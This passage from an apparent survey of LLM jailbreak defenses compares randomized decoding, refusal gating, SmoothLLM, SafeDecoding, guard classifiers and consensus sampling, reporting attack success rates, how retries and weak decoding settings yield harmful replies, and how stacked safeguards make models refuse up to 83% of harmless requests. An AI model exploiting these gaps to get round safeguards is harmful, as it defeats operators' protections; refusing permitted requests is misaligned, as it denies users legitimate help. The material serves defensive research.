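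Full compliance was nevertheless lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to count as compliance. A low average also offers little protection against attackers who can retry. At least one reply complied in 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs, and among those pairs the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant reply was two.

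To measure the effect of retrying, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8 and with no jailbreak. With one reply per request, the model judge had found no harmful replies. With 100, it found at least one for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%. FlexLLM similarly gives an attacker another chance each time it draws new settings.

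A wide range of settings also increases the chance of using a weak one. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful replies under different decoding settings. For 30 of 128 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, they found none under the default settings but some under others. This supports FlexLLM's use of a grid to learn which settings are safe before using them, and it also makes the direction of the weights critical.

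### Keeping refusals and randomizing the rest

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to randomize replies without losing refusals. The system starts a reply with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and compares the opening words with a list of known refusals. If they match, it finishes that reply and returns it. As soon as they stop matching, it discards the attempt and samples a new reply at the higher temperature. Most requests that the model would answer therefore need only a few extra tokens.

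The team tested seven models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. At temperature 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding. The gate raised this to 98.3% and increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% for requests the models didn't refuse.

The benefit was larger when the team drew ten replies per prompt. Of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, between 14.5% and 38.2% received at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal under ordinary sampling, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with the gate. FlexLLM's temperatures stop at 1.0, so it probably loses fewer refusals even without the gate.

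The gate uses a phrase list to detect refusals, and it missed 2.5% of greedy refusals on Llama 3.1 and 20.3% on Qwen2.5, mostly because the replies opened with wording that wasn't on the list. More importantly, the gate can stop random sampling from making a model less safe, but it adds no protection when greedy decoding already complies, as it often does after a successful jailbreak.

An operator with only API access could get a similar effect by requesting a full reply at temperature 0 and sampling a second one if the first isn't a refusal. Howard and colleagues found that this nearly doubled the response time. The method also requires a model that still accepts a temperature setting.

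### The adaptive test

Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that FlexLLM looks for "I'm sorry" and tells the model not to use the phrase. They tested this with GCG and AutoDAN on Llama 2 and report a 0% attack success rate for both. But in their main results, both attacks also scored 0% on Llama 2 with no defense, so the test can't show whether FlexLLM helped.

An attacker is also unlikely to target the phrase, because FlexLLM checks for it only during setup, when the operator controls the test prompts. An attacker who knew about the defense would more likely search for a prompt that works under many settings, or send the same prompt repeatedly until a favorable draw came up. The paper tests neither attack.

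### Cost and effect on ordinary users

FlexLLM needs no training, but setting it up means testing 3,990 combinations of settings on 50 requests, which takes 199,500 replies. The operator has to repeat this for each new model because the safest settings differ between models. Leaving the length limit out of the search would reduce the number of replies to 39,900 with little loss, since the limit doesn't affect how the model picks each token.

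Chen and colleagues chart inference time on Vicuna and describe FlexLLM as one of the faster defenses, though they don't state the times in the text. Some of the speed may come from the length limit, which cuts long replies short. If all the combinations were equally likely, two replies in five would be limited to 100 tokens or fewer, roughly 75 words. That could frustrate anyone who asks for an essay or a computer program.

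The evaluation wouldn't detect this problem. It measures quality by perplexity, or how predictable the text is to a language model, and only on Vicuna's replies to the attacks. A refusal or half an answer can score well. The paper doesn't test ordinary questions, though one of its aims is to preserve the quality of those answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the settings may make a service less consistent for its users, and suggest combining FlexLLM with other defenses. They also warn that attackers could misuse their method of selecting prompts.

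## Protection and cost compared with other defenses

Most other jailbreak defenses keep one model with fixed settings and change the prompt, the first words of the reply, or whether the user sees the reply. Consensus sampling is the defense most similar to the 2023 system. It also draws an answer at random from a pool of models, but it tends to reject answers that the other models would be unlikely to write.

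### Changing the prompt or the reply

SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the system sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals and returns one from the larger group. A jailbreak string tuned token by token often stops working when its characters change, while an ordinary question usually stays readable.

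A majority vote is safer than a random pick only if most of the altered copies no longer work. Suppose the model answers five copies, and each answer independently has a 30% chance of being harmful and is otherwise a refusal. A random pick would be harmful 30% of the time, but a majority vote only 16% of the time. If the chance per copy were 70%, the vote would raise the risk to 84%.

SafeDecoding changes the first few tokens of the reply. The operator fine-tunes a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests, then combines the two models' probabilities. If the original gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the copy gives it $p'_i$, the new value, before rescaling, is

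$$p_i + \alpha\,(p'_i - p_i)$$

With α = 3, a refusing opening with a probability of 15% in the original model and 40% in the copy rises to 90%. The original model then writes the rest of the response alone. Unlike refusal-gated decoding, this can produce a refusal even when the original model's most likely opening is compliant.

Guard classifiers are separate models trained to recognize harmful text. They check the prompt, the reply or both, and block what they classify as harmful. Luo and Han (2026) tested guards on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against five attacks in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Llama Guard 3, which checked the replies, cut attack success by an average of 67% relative to no defense. Two guards that checked the prompts, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, together cut it by 87%. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success on undefended models, so an attack designed to evade the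 guards could do better.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from the idea that an answer is more likely to be safe if several models could have produced it with similar probability. The operator has $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without having to know which. The operator also sets $R$, the maximum number of rounds. In each round, the system does the following:

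1. It picks a model at random and has it write an answer $y$.
2. It computes the probability that each of the $k$ models would write exactly that answer, and sorts these from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. It returns the answer with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}$$

If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After $R$ rejections it abstains, which means the user gets no answer.

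The numerator is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, and the denominator is the average of all of them. With $s=2$, if three models give an answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.001 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.001/0.1007, so the system accepts the answer about 1% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, the ratio is 0.265/0.2767, so it accepts the answer about 96% of the time.

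When $s=k$, the two averages are the same and the system always accepts the first answer. It then picks at random, like the 2023 system without its filter.

The safety guarantee follows from the ratio. The chance that a round proposes $y$ is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio leaves the average of the $s$ smallest. In the first example, a round returns the answer with probability 0.001, even though one model would write it 30% of the time. Adding this up over a set $U$ of unsafe answers, and over at most $R$ rounds, gives

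$$P(\text{unsafe answer}) \le R \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} r_{(i)}$$

where $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(s)}$ are the risks of the $s$ safest models, meaning their chances of producing an answer in $U$. The bound holds for any choice of $U$, so the system doesn't need a toxicity score or any other definition of harm.

Suppose three models have a 0.1%, 0.1% and 90% risk of responding unsafely to a prompt. Picking one at random gives an unsafe response 30% of the time. With $s=2$ and $R=4$, consensus sampling gives one at most 0.4% of the time. But if a jailbreak transfers well and the risks are 60%, 70% and 90%, the bound is 260%, so it provides no guarantee.

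This is why Kalai and colleagues think their method suits backdoors better than jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave. To defeat consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models. A jailbreak can work on many models without any tampering, so the method would help against jailbreaks only if enough of the models became safer.

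The method also needs the models to agree often enough to give an answer. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each answer. It is 1 if their probabilities are identical and 0 if they never write the same answer. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 5% would then take 29 rounds, which would make the risk bound 29 times the average risk of the two safest models.

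Real chatbots may overlap far less than that. Two models can give the same advice in different words, and their overlap can shrink exponentially as replies get longer. Overlap is easier to get with tightly constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions. Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models send short hints to one small model that writes the reply, but they leave most of this problem to future work.

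The consensus sampling experiment with real models used images instead of chatbot replies. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a credit card number in its image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, which different chatbots would not.

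*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. When every round fails, it returns one of the rejected answers. This adds a term to the risk bound equal to the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. The extra term is small only if the models overlap enough for most queries to succeed before the fallback, so this version still needs overlap.

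### Whether defenses fail together

Combining defenses works best when they fail on different prompts. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of prompts that get past two safeguards, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each safeguard misses 20% of prompts, both miss 4% when their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 13.6%.

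When a system chooses between models at random, the correlation between their failures matters only if an attacker can retry. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 20% of prompts. A single attempt against a randomly chosen model succeeds 20% of the time whatever the correlation. But an attacker who keeps resending a prompt will eventually succeed if it works on either model, which is true of 36% of prompts if the failures are independent and 26.4% if the correlation is 0.6. Diversity strengthens a system in which an attack must get past every component, but it can help a persistent attacker who has to get past only one.

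Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much seven safeguards overlap in the harmful requests they fail on. The safeguards were a guard classifier, a SmoothLLM-style defense with four altered copies, a system prompt that encourages refusal, two filters for unusual text, and two detectors that read the model's internal activations. In the main experiment, all seven protected the same model, Vicuna, so the results don't show how often different models fail together.

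The main attack searched for combinations of stock sentences to place before each of 100 harmful requests. The researchers ran it three times against each safeguard, with the attack taking that safeguard into account, and three times with no safeguard. Between pairs of runs with no safeguard, attack successes had an average correlation of 0.620. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore show about the same correlation between their failures.

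Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, so none was clearly above this baseline. Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Pairs that included the guard had correlations of 0.11 or less, mainly because the guard blocked nearly everything. These figures can't be used directly in the formula above because the attack generated different prompts for each safeguard.

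A second attack used a language model to rewrite its prompts in response to the target's replies. It tried about one-thirtieth as many prompts as the first attack.

| Defense on Vicuna | Success of sentence search | Success of model rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| SmoothLLM-style vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

The guard looked like an excellent defense against the first attack but made little difference against the second. The comparison is somewhat biased against the guard, because the searches against each safeguard continued from prompts already found against the undefended model. Even so, a weaker attack got past the guard about six times as often as the stronger one did, so testing a defense against a single attack can be very misleading.

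The vote's effect also depended on the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested prompts found against the vote on each model with and without it. On Vicuna, the vote lowered attack success from 74% to 60%. On Llama 2, success was 42% without the vote and 53% with it, although that difference could be due to chance. The vote cut success on Vicuna from 32% to 5% when the attack used a single fixed string, which is the kind of attack SmoothLLM was designed to stop.

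Testing the safeguards separately overstated their combined strength. When the researchers attacked the six safeguards other than the guard as one system, 57% of attempts succeeded, compared with the 47% that the separate results had suggested.

### How much models differ

Luo and Han's table of attack results is more relevant to a pool of models. They sent 100 harmful requests to six undefended models and counted a request as successful if any attempt within a fixed limit worked. The table below gives the percentage of successful requests for six of their 19 attacks.

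| Attack | Attempts allowed | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (template and string) | 15 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 | 59 |
| DSN (strings that suppress refusals) | 15 | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 | 55 |
| SequentialBreak (request hidden in a larger task) | 36 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 | 93 |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 36 | 98 | 58 | 81 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
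| MultiJail (translation) | 36 | 100 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting by a model) | 80 | 91 | 81 | 91 | 95 | 87 | 12 | 76 |

The last column shows the expected attack success rate if the operator picked one model at random for each request and kept it for every attempt. For FlipAttack that would be 70%, compared with 0% for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Over all 19 attacks, a random pick averages 51%, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even a pool of the two most resistant models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, averages 20%.

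Making a new random draw for every attempt, as in the 2023 system, would probably protect less well. The Adaptive attack eventually succeeded against three of the six models on every request, and an attacker with 15 attempts would almost certainly reach at least one of them.

No model was the safest against every attack, which is the best argument for using a pool of models. Llama 2, for example, was the most resistant to the Adaptive attack but the least resistant to DSN. However, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, on 17 of the 19 attacks, so an operator who knew this would have had little reason to add the other models.

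Requiring the models to agree wouldn't have stopped SequentialBreak either. The attack worked on at least 97 of the 100 requests for five of the six models, so any majority of the pool would have included several vulnerable ones. At least 95 of the requests must have succeeded against both Llama 2 and GPT-4o.

None of these models is current. Luo and Han report that in pilot runs, attacks almost never succeeded against the strongest commercial models. An older or cheaper model added to a pool with one of those models could therefore account for most of the pool's risk.

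### Cost and effect on ordinary users

Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured the side effects of eleven defenses on open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026). SmoothLLM increased response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B, and lowered the model's accuracy on school math problems from 81% to 55%. On all six models tested, it also increased outright refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, by 0.4 to 8.8 percentage points. Luo and Han dropped SmoothLLM before their attack tests because other methods of changing the prompt preserved answer quality better.

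Llama Guard left the math score unchanged but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 53% to 15% in health and from 31% to 9% in law.

The table combines these results with the classification of defenses in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers the access and training that SmoothLLM, SafeDecoding and Llama Guard require.

| Defense | Model calls per query | Access needed | Training needed | Effect on ordinary users |
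|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 system | 8, plus scoring | Text replies from every model | Small refusal classifier | Not tested; quality varies with the model picked |
| FlexLLM | 1 | Decoding settings and system prompt | None, but 199,500 test replies | Not tested on ordinary questions; may cut replies short |
| SmoothLLM | 1 per copy | Text replies | None | Much slower; less accurate; more refusals |
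| SafeDecoding | 1, plus a second model for the first tokens | Model internals | Fine-tuned copy of the model | Little delay by design; not tested by Zhang and colleagues |
| Guard classifier | 1, plus 1 or 2 guard checks | Text of prompts or replies | None with a ready-made guard | Blocks some harmless requests; effect varies by subject |
| Consensus sampling | Up to R answers, each scored by all k models | Each model's probability for any given answer | None | Abstains when models disagree; not tested on chatbot questions |

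An operator who gets only text back from an API can't use SafeDecoding or consensus sampling. Of the remaining options that researchers have tested on ordinary requests, guards add the least overhead. In Luo and Han's tests, two guards that checked prompts added no measurable delay but lowered an answer-quality score by about 10%. Adding more guards, including two that checked replies, raised the average reduction in attack success from 87% to 95% and added about half a second of delay.

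Stacking many defenses can make a chatbot nearly unusable. Vicuna alone refused 8% of the harmless requests that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried. With the guard it refused 26%, and with all seven safeguards it refused 83%, including 23 of 100 requests that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse.
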